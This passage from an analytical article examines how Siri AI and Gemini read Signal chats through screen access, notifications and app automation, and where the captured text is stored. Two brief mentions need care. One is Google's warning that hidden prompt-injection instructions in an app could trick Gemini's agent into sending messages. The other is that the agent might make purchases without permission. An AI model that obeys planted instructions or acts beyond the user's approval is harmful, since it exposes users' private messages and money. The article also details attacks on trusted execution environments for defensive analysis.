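That last duty would be critical for a messenger with disappearing messages. If Signal put its chats in the index, it would have to delete both the original and the indexed copy of Ana's message on time. An app that submits nothing avoids this problem. According to Apple, Siri has no index entries for such an app, so Ben can't close Signal and ask Siri what Ana wrote last month.

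Developers who don't want to add their content to the index can still let Siri search their apps. In one method, Siri sends the app a structured description of what the user wants, and the app returns the matching items. Cancio uses this method for the songs in CosmoTunes and recommends it for collections that are very large, change often or are stored on a server. A messaging app could use it to keep its archive out of the index, although Siri would still receive the results of each search.

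Apps can also tell the system what people do in them, which Apple calls donating an interaction. Another of Cancio's sample apps, a messenger named UnicornChat, reports each message that a user sends. The phone stores these reports in a temporary transcript, but Cancio doesn't say how long it keeps them. If someone often writes to the same friend in UnicornChat, Siri may eventually choose that app when the person asks to message the friend. Many of Signal's users want to protect records of whom they write to and how often, even if the records contain no message text. Apps don't have to donate interactions, though, and the phone can't learn about these actions this way unless they do.

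Apple has since widened the range of material that Siri AI can use. The anoni.net community's summary of the release notes for iOS 27.2, which came out on 26 October 2026, lists these new sources:

- photos attached to conversations in Messages
- the people invited to events in Calendar
- voicemails
- Safari's browsing history and Reading List
- past conversations with Siri AI

None of the first four gives Siri access to Signal's message database. The fifth could matter more to Signal's users because it lets people ask Siri about its earlier answers. MacRumors' *iOS 27.2 Features* (2026) gives the example of asking about a restaurant Siri recommended earlier. If Siri had repeated the time of Ana's clinic appointment to Ben, he could now ask for it again after Signal had deleted her message.

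### Who has Siri AI

iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later, but Siri AI needs newer hardware. It works on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max and on every model from the iPhone 16 onwards. Many people with iOS 27 therefore don't have it, including everyone with a standard iPhone 15.

Not all phones that support Siri AI get the same version. MacRumors' *Which iPhones Support Every iOS 27 Feature?* (July 2026) listed only the iPhone 17 Pro, the 17 Pro Max and the iPhone Air as supporting every new Siri feature. These phones run Apple's most powerful on-device model. Apple gives more expressive voices and better dictation as examples of what that model adds, but doesn't list Onscreen Awareness.

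Siri AI launched in English only. iOS 27.2 added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. In early November, Siri AI still did not support Chinese, although some of Apple's other AI features do.

Apple doesn't offer Siri AI in mainland China, where it is still working through regulatory requirements. In the European Union, Siri AI is available on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones or iPads, because of a dispute between Apple and regulators over the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Apple contradicted itself about the Apple Watch on the day it announced Siri AI. Its main press release listed the watch among the devices that would get Siri AI in the EU, but Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) ruled it out because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. The second statement is probably correct, since it gives a technical reason.

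These limits apply to the device on which someone reads a message, wherever the sender lives. If a person in Paris whose iPhone lacks Siri AI writes to a friend in Chicago whose iPhone has it, the friend's Siri can read the message from the screen unless something on that phone blocks it.

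## How does Gemini read an Android phone's screen?

Google added Gemini's screen-reading and app-operating features to Android one at a time, and gave several of them more than one name. News reports tend to treat them as a single feature. In an article on Signal's block, for example, Keverenge mentions that Gemini can order food in other companies' apps and that it can analyse the screen automatically. Gemini can do both, but through separate features with separate permissions. When it orders a pizza, it works in the pizza app in the background and doesn't need to read the Signal chat that the user has open.

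### What "Gemini Intelligence" covers

Gemini Intelligence is the broadest of the names. Brooks (2026), a Google vice-president, introduced it in May in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* as a set of features for Android's most advanced devices. The features let Gemini carry out tasks in other apps, help people browse in Chrome, fill in forms and build widgets for the home screen. They also include Rambler, a dictation tool in Google's keyboard that turns rambling speech into a concise message. If Ana dictates a Signal message with Rambler, Google's software handles her words before Signal encrypts them. Brooks writes that Google uses the audio only for live transcription and doesn't save it.

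Screen context isn't on Brooks's list, and it came out five months earlier. Brooks treats the screen as a possible starting point for a task. In one example, a user holds the power button over a grocery list in a notes app and asks Gemini to fill a delivery cart. The same request would make sense over a Signal chat in which Ana has sent Ben a shopping list.

Whittaker names Gemini Intelligence as the Android counterpart of Apple's Onscreen Awareness, but she links to Google's help page on screen actions, which explains screen context. Klosowski links to the same page and uses the narrower name. The difference affects how many people Signal's warning applies to, because Gemini Intelligence needs a recent, expensive phone, while the help page describes screen context for Android phones and tablets in general.

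### Two ways to ask about the screen

A user opens Gemini by holding the power button or saying "Hey Google", according to Google's *Gemini* product page. Gemini then appears over the current app, sometimes with a row of buttons that Google calls screen actions. If the user taps "Ask about…", they can add a question before submitting anything. The other buttons submit the screen's content immediately, unless the user has turned off automatic submission. Google writes that Gemini will "upload the info on your screen" after such a tap, so the content may leave the phone.

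Until December 2025, users normally tapped to show Gemini the screen. That month, Android Authority's *Gemini stops making you manually hit 'Ask about screen'* (2025) reported that Gemini could look at the screen automatically. With this feature, called screen context, Gemini determines whether to look.

Google gives no general rule for when Gemini will read the screen. If Ben has Ana's message about the clinic open and asks, "What's the weather on Thursday?", he can't tell in advance whether Gemini will read the message. With the old method, he didn't have to guess, because he chose to share the chat by tapping.

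The older method, "Ask about…", works whether screen context is on or off, as *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* points out.

### How Android hands over the screen

Google has published a fairly detailed account of the layer beneath these features. Android's developer guide and Google's *VoiceInteractionSession*, a reference page for programmers, together explain how the contents of a screen get from an app to an assistant:

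1. The user chooses an assistant in the phone's settings. It doesn't have to be Google's, because other developers can write assistants that use the same interface.
2. The user summons the assistant, and Android starts a session for it. The request can carry two flags, SHOW_WITH_ASSIST for the screen text and SHOW_WITH_SCREENSHOT for a picture.
3. If the request carries the first flag, Android collects the text and layout of the app on the screen. It also gives the app a chance to add details. A music app, for example, can supply a web address for the album that the user is looking at.
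4. Android delivers the result to the assistant as an AssistStructure, an outline of the app's windows with the text in each part.
5. If the request carries the second flag, Android delivers a screenshot through a different function, as an ordinary image.

The assistant therefore receives the screen's text and a screenshot separately, and it can get one without the other. For example, if the user has blocked screenshots in the settings, the assistant may get only the text. If an app has marked its window as secure, the assistant gets an empty outline instead of the text, and the app can also block the screenshot.

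An assistant can have a copy of the screen before the user asks anything. If it requests this data when its session starts, Android delivers the data "as part of showing the session UI", which means as the assistant appears. If Gemini works this way, its inference about whether a question needs the screen decides only whether it uses the copy. Google doesn't say whether Gemini requests both kinds of data every time it opens, but it does say that Gemini shows suggestions when someone opens it over certain apps, videos and files. Gemini must therefore receive at least some information about the screen at that moment.

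The interface can also give the assistant text from apps the user isn't asking about. When two apps share the screen, Android sends the assistant data from each one separately and identifies which one the user was working in. If Ben has a recipe in the top half of the screen and his chat with Ana in the bottom half, an assistant he summons to convert cups to grams can receive the text of both. The assistant can ignore the chat, but the interface doesn't require it to.

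According to Android's guide, app developers who want to block an assistant must mark every window as secure, including each dialog box, because no setting covers a whole app. Even then, Android still runs the app's own code for supplying extra details, so a carelessly written app could reveal information from a secure window. An app can also use this code to detect an assistant's request and react to it, as Signal now does on Android. Employers have a simpler option, because an administrator can stop Android from collecting assistant data throughout the work profile, the part of a phone that holds an employee's work apps.

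### "Use text from screen" and "Use screenshot"

Gemini's settings have two options for screen context, "Use text from screen" and "Use screenshot". These match the two things Android delivers through this interface so closely that Gemini almost certainly uses it, although Google's help page doesn't mention the interface.

Android also has two options for the chosen assistant, one for text and one for screenshots, and these probably block more than Gemini's do. According to Google's reference page, an assistant never receives data that the user has blocked in the system settings. An assistant can also opt out of receiving either kind of data, and Gemini's options may work that way. That would explain why "Ask about…" can still use the screen when both of Gemini's options are off.

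The screen text and the screenshot contain some of the same information. Suppose Ana's chat contains her message about Thursday and a photo of her appointment card. The screenshot includes both. The screen text includes the message, but it can't include the writing on the card unless Signal supplies a description of the photo. Ben would gain little by turning off only the text option, because a model can read the words in the screenshot. If he turned off only the screenshot option, Gemini would still get the message but not the card.

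Android's interface also gives Gemini an advantage over Siri AI, which has to read an app's pixels when the app has no annotations. Gemini doesn't have to recognise letters in an image, so it is less likely to misread a phone number or an unusual name.

### Notifications and Device Assistance

Gemini reads notifications through a different feature. In *Gemini on Pixel 11 Pro testing 'Device help' tool*, Li reported in August 2026 that Google had renamed this feature from Utilities to "Device Assistance". Most of its functions have little to do with messages, such as setting alarms, opening apps, turning on the torch and changing the volume.

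A user can also ask Gemini, "What messages did I get from Sasha?" According to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*, Gemini then reads the messages from the phone's notifications. It summarises long ones unless the user asks for the full text, and it can draft and send a reply. It can't read or play picture, video or audio messages.

Device Assistance works even when Signal isn't open. If Ben is driving and asks for his messages from Ana, Gemini can read out the one about the clinic. If he answers, "Reply saying I'll drive you", Gemini handles the reply too. Device Assistance therefore covers both incoming and outgoing messages, while a question about the screen mostly concerns messages that have already arrived.

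Device Assistance connects to Gemini automatically, but Ben must still have given the Google app access to his notifications. Reading messages aloud from a locked phone requires further settings, including one for sensitive notifications. Gemini gets only what the notification contains, so it can't get the text of Ana's message if Ben has hidden message text in his notifications.

On phones with Google's Pixel Screenshots app, Device Assistance also lets a user ask Gemini to search saved screenshots for a particular item. If Ben once took a screenshot of Ana's chat, Gemini may find it long after the message has disappeared from Signal. Unlike with Recall, Ben must have taken the screenshot himself.

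Google is still expanding the feature. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) lists Device Assistance among the features in Google's November announcement that draw on a user's email, calendar and device data.

### Connected Apps

Device Assistance is one of Gemini's Connected Apps, a group of services that Gemini can use directly, without looking at the screen. For example, it can summarise emails in Gmail, play a song on Spotify or send a WhatsApp message. Some connect automatically, and the selection varies by phone and country. Most require Keep Activity, the setting that saves a user's Gemini history, to be on. When it is off, Gemini on Android can use only Device Assistance, WhatsApp and the phone's default calling and messaging apps.

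A connection doesn't necessarily give Gemini access to everything in an app. Google's *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android* explains that Gemini can send texts through the default messaging app but can't use that connection to read or summarise messages. Gemini also can't write to group chats. Someone who wants Gemini to read a text has to use the screen or notifications instead.

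Developers can also choose to give Gemini access to their apps through AppFunctions, which Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes as a way for an app to list things it can do so that an AI agent can find and run them on the phone. It is roughly Android's equivalent of Apple's App Toolbox. Developers can also connect an agent to their company's servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving AI models access to outside tools. A server connection would be of little use for reading Signal chats, because Signal's servers can't decrypt them.

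EFF confirmed that Signal offers no integration with Gemini, so Ben can't ask Gemini to search his Signal archive for the name of Ana's clinic. In ordinary use, Gemini can read his Signal messages only through the screen and notifications, and Signal can't block either simply by declining to work with Google.

### How Gemini operates an app

When no connection can do a job, Gemini may be able to use the app as a person would, by reading its screen and tapping. Google's help pages call this screen automation, and journalists usually call it task automation. A part of Android called Computer Control makes it possible.

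Suppose Ben asks for a ride to the airport. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* explains that Gemini first checks whether a Connected App can arrange it. If not, Gemini may ask for details and show Ben a plan to approve. The first time, it also needs his permission to read and operate other apps. He can always allow this, have Gemini ask every time, or refuse.

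Gemini then starts the ride app on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software, while Ben goes on using his phone. It uses the copy of the app he already has, along with its data, which may include his home address and past trips. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a loop in which the assistant takes a screenshot of the app, works out what to do next, does it and takes another screenshot. Ben can watch this live, take over or stop it.

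*Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a test of Gemini's task automation on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra. Siddiqui asked for a meal through the Indian delivery app Zomato. Gemini first had to get past a screen about dark mode. It then searched for the restaurant, found the dish, picked the right portion size and put it in the cart, along with a free dessert. It left the payment to Siddiqui. *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026) covers grocery shopping, food orders and rides. Singh found the experience futuristic but imperfect.

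#### When the user has to confirm

Google uses two kinds of safeguard. Gemini may hand control back to the user to enter a password or payment details, sign in, create an account or complete a purchase. For some other steps, such as sending a message to a driver or changing a delivery address, it "aims to ask" for confirmation and then continues on its own.

Brooks describes the final confirmation as the user's job, but Google warns on the help page that Gemini might buy something without permission, and it holds the user responsible for the result. Google also warns about prompt injection, such as hidden instructions in an app that trick the agent into sending messages through the app's chat function. It advises people to watch important tasks closely, which reduces the benefit of having Gemini work in the background.

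#### Which apps Gemini can operate

An app needs no special code for Computer Control, but it must be on a list that Google sends to phones from its servers. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, so that an imitation with the same name won't qualify. On 12 November, Siddiqui found 114 apps on the list for the current version of Android, eight more than two days earlier. The list for a test version had another 20. The feature worked with six apps when it launched in March.

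Most of the apps Siddiqui describes are for food, transport, travel and shopping, but the list also includes Slack, Microsoft Teams and Outlook, which hold a lot of private correspondence. Being listed doesn't guarantee that an app works, and Siddiqui found that Gemini couldn't yet operate Outlook or Word directly.

In a messenger, this access would be much broader than screen context, which shows Gemini the chat that Ben has open. An agent operating the app could open other chats and scroll back through them. Google says it designed Gemini to keep to the apps and actions relevant to the task. A messenger's developer would have to trust that design and Google's choice of apps for the list.

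### Defaults, languages and phones

| Feature | Before the user changes any settings | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask about…" | Gemini offers the button over some apps and files | The Gemini app on Android |
| Screen context | Google doesn't say whether it is on | Only when people use Gemini in English |
| Reading notifications | Off until the user grants access | Google is releasing it gradually |
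| Connected Apps | Some connect automatically | Varies by phone, country and language |
| Operating apps | Gemini needs permission the first time | Selected phones, for adults in the US, South Korea, the UK, India and Japan |

The most important detail for Signal's users, whether screen context is on by default, is also the hardest to establish. Android Authority reported in 2025 that people with privacy concerns can disable the feature, which suggests that it starts switched on. But *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* refers to people who "have turned on" screen context, which suggests the opposite. Google may also have chosen different defaults for different phones or at different times. Users have to check Gemini's settings to find out.

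As of 29 November 2026, screen context still worked only for people using Gemini in English. Google doesn't mention the language on the screen, so Gemini may read a French message just as well on the phone of a friend who speaks to it in English. Google offers the Gemini app in places including Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, but mainland China was not on its list in October.

Gemini's ability to operate apps is the least widely available of these features. In June it was available only in English, in the US and South Korea, to people with a personal Google account. Google added the UK, India and Japan on 10 November. According to Rijo, it works in those three countries on the Pixel 10, the Pixel 11 and Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones. On the same day, Google extended the wider set of features to the Pixel 10 and the Motorola Signature 27 (Thirumalai, 2026, *Gemini Intelligence*). Samsung's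 newest folding phones had received them over the summer.

The assistant interface is part of Android, so it should work much the same on a Samsung phone as on a Pixel. The differences are mostly in the apps Gemini works with. On phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, OnePlus and several other makers, for example, Gemini sets alarms in the maker's own clock app. It can also search Samsung's photo gallery on phones that have it. Menus vary too, and some Android phones don't come with the Gemini app.

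Phone makers have more influence over which assistant can operate apps than over which can read the screen. A user can choose another company's assistant and let it read the screen, but Google reserves Computer Control for an assistant the manufacturer has preinstalled. An outside company that wants its agent to press buttons in other apps needs another method, such as accessibility access.

### Reading without a request

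Screen context reads the screen during a conversation that the user has started. Google has also worked on suggestions that appear before the user opens Gemini. The Pixel 10 came with Magic Cue, which offers information and actions when it predicts they will be useful. It runs on Gemini Nano, a small model on the phone.

In April 2026, Android Authority's *Here's your first look at Google's upcoming 'Proactive Assistance' feature for Gemini* reported on a similar feature in development. The feature would use screen contents, notifications and data from selected apps, and would process everything on the device. In July, 9to5Google's *Google might rebrand Pixel Magic Cue as Gemini 'Proactive Assistance'* found text in unfinished versions of Google's apps suggesting that Google might rename Magic Cue. Such text shows what Google was preparing, but companies sometimes drop features before release.

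If Google releases Proactive Assistance in this form, it will be Android's closest counterpart to Recall, because it will read the screen without the user asking. Keeping the data on the phone would reduce the risk. Letting users choose apps might help less than it seems to, because in the text that 9to5Google found, the choice covers sources such as Gmail and Calendar, while "what's on your screen" is a separate item. Leaving Signal off the list of sources might not stop the feature from reading an open Signal chat.

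Signal has a similar worry about Siri AI and advises Mac users to exclude Signal in the system settings so that Siri AI doesn't proactively read their messages.

| | Gemini on Android | Siri AI on iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The user holds the power button or says "Hey Google", then asks a question or taps "Ask about…" | The user says "Siri", presses the side button or swipes down, then makes a request |
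| Form of the data | Screen text and a screenshot, which Android delivers separately | What Siri can read in the pixels, plus records from apps whose developers have added annotations |
| Unprompted reading | Gemini can decide for itself that a question needs the screen; Google has been developing suggestions that use the screen without any question | Apple describes none for Onscreen Awareness, but doesn't say whether Siri reads the screen during unrelated requests |

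## Are Signal chats being captured, and where does the captured text go?

Near the start of Signal's announcement, Whittaker writes that Signal is restricting AI agents from "potentially capturing and storing your Signal data". A few paragraphs later, she writes that sensitive data "is being captured, stored" and made available to a local database or a remote server. The second claim is stronger because it describes something that is happening to Signal's users now, not just something an assistant could do, so it needs evidence.

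Whittaker reports that Signal's developers spent considerable time over several months investigating Android and iOS forensically to learn what happens when AI systems access an app's data. She doesn't say which phones they examined, what they found or whether any Signal text had left a phone. She mentions the work mainly to show how little Apple and Google have documented. Signal may well know more than it has published, but nobody outside the organization can check.

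Google and Apple haven't provided the missing information. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Google declined to comment and Apple did not immediately respond, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*.

Whether the stronger claim is true depends on what "being captured" means. Apple and Google both document that their assistants can read a chat when the user asks about the screen. An assistant could also record chats routinely without being asked, as Recall does. Whittaker calls the problem "similar to Microsoft Recall", which a reader could easily take to mean routine recording. Signal has published no evidence that Siri AI or Gemini records chats routinely, and that isn't how Apple describes Onscreen Awareness or how Google describes screen context.

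### Testing what a phone sends

A researcher could record a phone's internet traffic while leaving a Signal chat open on the screen for a while and then asking the assistant about it. If the phone contacted Apple or Google only after the question, that would suggest the assistant reads the screen on request. Regular uploads before the question would suggest something closer to Recall. The test would miss any copy that the phone saved but didn't send. Phones also encrypt what they send, so the researcher might see only the size, time and destination of each upload.

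EFF's guide, which predates Siri AI, describes one such finding. Researchers confirmed that when someone dictated a WhatsApp message to Siri, the phone sent the text to Apple's servers. According to Apple's privacy policy, the phone also sends the recipient's phone number and other identifiers. Apple replied that this was expected behaviour for apps that use SiriKit, its older system for connecting apps to Siri. It also said it doesn't store the transcript unless the user has agreed to help improve Siri and dictation.

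The finding shows that a message can reach Apple even though WhatsApp encrypts it end to end. If Ben dictates "I'll drive you to the clinic" to Siri, WhatsApp carries an encrypted copy to Ana and Apple receives a readable one. But the finding concerns the old Siri and a message the user chose to speak. It doesn't show what happens to a message from someone else that is merely on the screen.

In June 2026 Scientific American reported that no independent researchers had tested the new Siri "in the wild". Apple hadn't released it yet. Someone may have run an equivalent test of Siri AI since September, but Signal doesn't cite one.

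### What leaves an Android phone

The best evidence for Signal's claim about Gemini comes from Google, which acknowledges that tapping a screen action triggers an upload. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists "screens you ask about" among the information that people share with Gemini, and "screen content (to help you act on it)" among the device data that Google collects through the mobile apps. When a user adds a screenshot with a screen action, Google reads the text with Google Lens, its image-recognition technology, and then uses the information "just like any other prompt".

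Suppose Ben taps "Ask about…" over his chat with Ana and asks how to get to her clinic. Google says it then receives the contents of his screen. Signal is therefore right that a remote server can receive a chat, and Google's statement is enough to show this without forensic work.

Google is less clear about screen context and doesn't explain when the phone uploads it. If Gemini receives a copy of the screen as it opens and then determines that the question doesn't need it, the copy might never leave the phone, or the phone might already have sent it with the question. A test of the phone's network traffic could probably show which happens.

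What happens to the text of notifications is even less clear. EFF searched the documentation for Utilities, now called Device Assistance, and found no clear explanation of what Google collects, stores or sends to its servers when Gemini reads a notification. Google answered EFF's questions with a general statement about protecting user data. EFF concluded that Google has no technical limit on its access to the text. That goes a little too far, because a vague answer doesn't prove that no limit exists, but Google could easily have described one in its reply.

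### How long Google keeps a chat, and who may read it

Keep Activity, the setting for Gemini's history, controls most of what happens to the text after Gemini has answered. It is on by default for people aged 18 or over, according to Google's help pages as quoted by the technology site Notebookcheck. While it is on, the saved history includes any uploads and screens the user has shared, and Google also uses this material to train its AI models.

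| Situation | How long Google keeps the chat with Gemini | What people at Google or its contractors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Activity on | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion | Review some chats to improve Google's services and for safety |
| Keep Activity off, under the rules of October 2026 | 72 hours | Review chats for safety |
| History off, under the rules announced in November 2026 | Around two months | Review chats for safety |
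| A reviewer has already received the chat | Up to three years | Use the chat to assess and correct Gemini's answers |
| The user sends feedback with Keep Activity off | Up to three years, with up to 24 hours of earlier chats as context | Review the feedback and those chats |

Dellinger (2026), in *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months*, reported on 17 November that Google had just added the two-month rule to its privacy page. Google called the change a safety measure and declined to explain further to Dellinger. OpenAI and Anthropic keep comparable chats for about 30 days, though both may keep some for longer. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reported the same day that the update would reach users worldwide in the coming weeks. The update also brings an improvement, because people will be able to keep their history without letting Google train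 its models on it. Until now, they had to give up their history to opt out of training.

These periods matter most for disappearing messages. If Ben has Keep Activity on and asks Gemini about one of Ana's messages in the five minutes before it vanishes, Google may keep the screen he shared for 18 months. Signal can't delete that copy, and Ana can't find out about it. Ben can delete it, but that doesn't remove any copy a reviewer has already received.

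Google reviews only "a subset" of chats and gives no figure, so the chance that a stranger reads Ana's message is probably small, but nobody outside Google can calculate it. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside reviewer. This protects Ben better than Ana, because a picture of their Signal chat still shows her name and her words.

Google warns users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. That is sensible advice for prompts Ben types himself, but when he shares his screen, most of the text may be Ana's, and she never saw the warning. For users in the EU and the UK, Google has to state a legal basis for processing personal data. For data about other people that a user gives to Gemini, it relies on "legitimate interests", which doesn't require those people's consent.

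Google also treats similar images of the screen differently. Gemini Live, the spoken version of Gemini, lets people share their screen as live video, and by default Google doesn't use those recordings to improve its services. But it handles a still screenshot from a screen action as an ordinary prompt, so if Keep Activity is on, Google can send the screenshot to reviewers and use it for training. The same setting covers the screenshots that Gemini takes while it operates an app. Google says that these screenshots can include anything visible in the app and that trained reviewers look at them, and it advises against using the feature for sensitive tasks.

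Google doesn't currently use chats with Gemini to choose advertisements, but it does hand over data in response to enforceable government requests. Signal has no readable messages on its servers to hand over, but Google may have a capture of one of Ben's screens.

For Gemini, Google's documents support much of what Whittaker wrote, including the word "stored", but only when someone asks Gemini about the screen while Signal is open. They don't support the idea that Google collects Signal chats from phones whose owners never use Gemini on them.

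### What Apple sends to its servers

Siri AI sends its harder requests to Private Cloud Compute partly because of the models' size. Scientific American cites a Bloomberg report that Apple's largest model derives from a version of Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even at half a byte each, those parameters would take up 600 gigabytes of memory, many times what a phone has.

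Apple doesn't say precisely which questions about the screen require a server. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) gives complex reasoning and "agentic tool-use" as examples of the most demanding work. Planning a journey from the details in a short chat might fall into that category, while summarising the chat might not. Ben can't tell from the wording of his question whether Siri will need a server to answer it.

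Apple has been clearer about notifications. EFF quotes Apple as saying that models on the phone summarize messages and notifications, and that when Siri reads unread messages aloud, their contents don't go to Apple's servers. Both statements predate Siri AI, so they may not cover everything the new assistant does with a message.

When a request does go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple promises to meet five requirements:

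- **Stateless computation.** The server uses the data to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees.** The design of the system enforces the rules, so they don't depend on staff following a policy.
- **No privileged runtime access.** Apple's engineers have no special way into a running server, even to fix a fault.
- **Non-targetability.** An attacker can't pick out one person's requests without a broad attack on the whole system.
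- **Verifiable transparency.** Outside researchers can check that the servers run the software that Apple has published.

If Apple meets them, Private Cloud Compute treats Ana's message very differently than Gemini does by default. Apple would have no 18-month record, no reviewers reading the chat and nothing to give a government that later asked for the message. A copy could still survive on Ben's side, since the Siri app keeps past conversations.

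Until this year, Apple ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips in its own data centres. It now also runs some of it on Google Cloud, using Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still controls the software, and its devices won't send data to servers running anything it hasn't approved. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every piece of Google's hardware in the system. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) interprets these precautions as a sign that Apple deeply distrusts the infrastructure it rents.

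#### What outsiders can inspect

Apple has promised to publish all the software for the Google Cloud servers in the compiled form that computers run. Researchers can also get tools for studying it and access to live servers in a research mode, through Apple's programme that pays people for finding security flaws. This is much more than most companies offer for a cloud service. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that most consumers lack the expertise to inspect code, but that publishing it at least lets others check Apple's claims.

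In June, Apple wrote that it would phase in the full set of protections for the newer, Google-hosted part over the summer and publish an updated security guide later in the year. Scientific American concluded that until Apple opened this arrangement to inspection, its security rested "largely on the company's word".

### How a phone checks a server

The protection on Google Cloud depends heavily on trusted execution environments. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that these environments separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. Google can own the machine while Intel's hardware keeps Google out of part of it.

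The phone can't see the server, so it needs some proof that the protection is real. This is called attestation, and it works roughly like this:

1. The server's processor encrypts the memory that the protected software uses, so the rest of the machine sees only scrambled data.
2. As the software loads, the system calculates a fingerprint of the code, called a measurement. If someone changes the measured code, the fingerprint changes too.
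3. The hardware puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with a secret key that the chipmaker has certified.
4. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the software it expects. It sends the message only if both are right.

The proof fails if something dangerous gets into the protected software without changing the fingerprint, or if someone steals the signing key, which would let them sign a false report. Researchers have recently done both, though not on Apple's system.

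#### The WhatsApp audit

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, built a system that uses trusted execution environments to offer AI features such as message summaries. Before the launch, it hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for flaws. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, which Trail of Bits published in April 2026, reports 28 issues. Eight were serious enough that an attacker might have bypassed the system's privacy guarantees.

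Several of them were flaws in the fingerprint. The system loaded some configuration settings after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used a setting to add code that logged every message, and the phone would still have received a valid report. The fingerprint also left out the tables that tell the operating system what hardware is present. An attacker could have added a fake device to those tables and used it to read messages from protected memory.

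Another flaw was that nothing tied a report to a particular connection, so someone who broke into a server once could have saved its report and keys and reused them indefinitely on a fake server. Meta fixed this by including a random number from each new connection in the report.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were low-severity or informational, and explained why. Trail of Bits found gaps in how Meta had built and deployed the system, but no fundamental flaw in the idea of a trusted execution environment. It said other companies' systems are likely to have the same gaps.

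Trail of Bits did not examine Private Cloud Compute in this audit, so the findings are not direct evidence about it. WhatsApp's system also uses AMD processors, while Apple names Intel processors for Google Cloud. The findings still make a general promise of hardware protection less convincing on its own, because Meta's design sounded much the same before the audit. Apple says it checks every component from the firmware up to the application, which is the right way to address the fingerprint problem. An audit of Apple's own servers would be needed to establish whether it does so without gaps.

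#### The TEE.fail attack

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on the hardware itself, which they first made public in October 2025. They built a small device that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard and records the data passing through. It cost them under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

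The data they recorded was encrypted, but these servers always encrypt the same data at the same memory location to the same value. An attacker can therefore list encrypted values whose contents are known, observe the encrypted values that appear while the processor uses its secret key, and match them against the list. Each match reveals another piece of the key.

Chuang and colleagues used the method to extract an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With the key, they could sign false reports for any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a different computer's report as their own while running the work without protection. They broke several applications this way, including a language model's chat interface.

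The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, so chipmakers consider the attack outside what their products promise to stop. According to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD plans no fix for its affected processors. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption on current chips with an update. Schneier disagrees with the chipmakers' position because physical access is "exactly the threat model" that these enclaves should address. He is right, given how companies advertise them. If enclaves are meant to keep a data centre's owner from reading the data, they need to withstand physical attacks, because the owner has access to every machine.

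The attack is more relevant to Apple than the WhatsApp audit is, because Apple says its Google Cloud servers use the same Intel and NVIDIA technologies. But Chuang and colleagues did not test Apple's system, and Apple has defences that their targets lacked. The easiest way to use the attack is to steal a key from a server at home and then pose as a trusted machine. Apple's record of approved hardware should stop that, since the impostor wouldn't be on the list. For the components that could leak user data, Apple also requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers, so a stolen Intel key shouldn't be enough. The researchers recommend that users of this hardware accept only specific processors known to be in secure places.

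A dishonest insider with access to an approved machine in one of Google's data centres would still be a threat. The insider would have to get around Apple's checks on the operating system as well, and couldn't easily get Ben's request sent to that machine. A spy agency might think it worth trying, but an abusive partner or an ordinary criminal has far easier ways to read Ben's chats, such as picking up his phone. The experiments covered Intel and AMD processors, so they don't show how well Apple's own chips would resist a similar attack.

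Google's rules for Gemini allow it to save chats and show some of them to reviewers. Google may protect parts of the service with hardware similar to the protected servers that Google Cloud supplies to Apple, but even a perfect trusted execution environment wouldn't stop Google from saving and reviewing chats as its rules allow.

### Is this private enough?

InfoQ quotes a discussion among practitioners that separates AI services into three groups. Some can access and keep everything a user sends, others promise to keep no logs, and a few aim for "zero operator access", meaning that nobody at the company can ever see the data. Gemini's standard settings put it in the first group, and Apple designed Private Cloud Compute for the third.

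The case for accepting Apple's approach is fairly strong. Ben already trusts Apple with the operating system that displays Ana's message, so a server that processes the same text for a few seconds and then deletes it adds limited risk. Researchers can inspect the software, and an attack on the hardware would be difficult and hard to aim at a particular person. Private Cloud Compute probably protects someone mainly worried about a data breach or a curious employee better than almost any other cloud AI service would.

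Critics such as Knodel and Fábrega reply that this is still a weaker promise than end-to-end encryption. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a companion to an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, dkg objects more bluntly that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially when the adversary is as powerful as the company running it. That argument was about Meta, which ran the servers for its own messenger. It applies less well to Apple on Google Cloud, because Apple controls the software and Google owns the data center, so a secret attack might need both companies.

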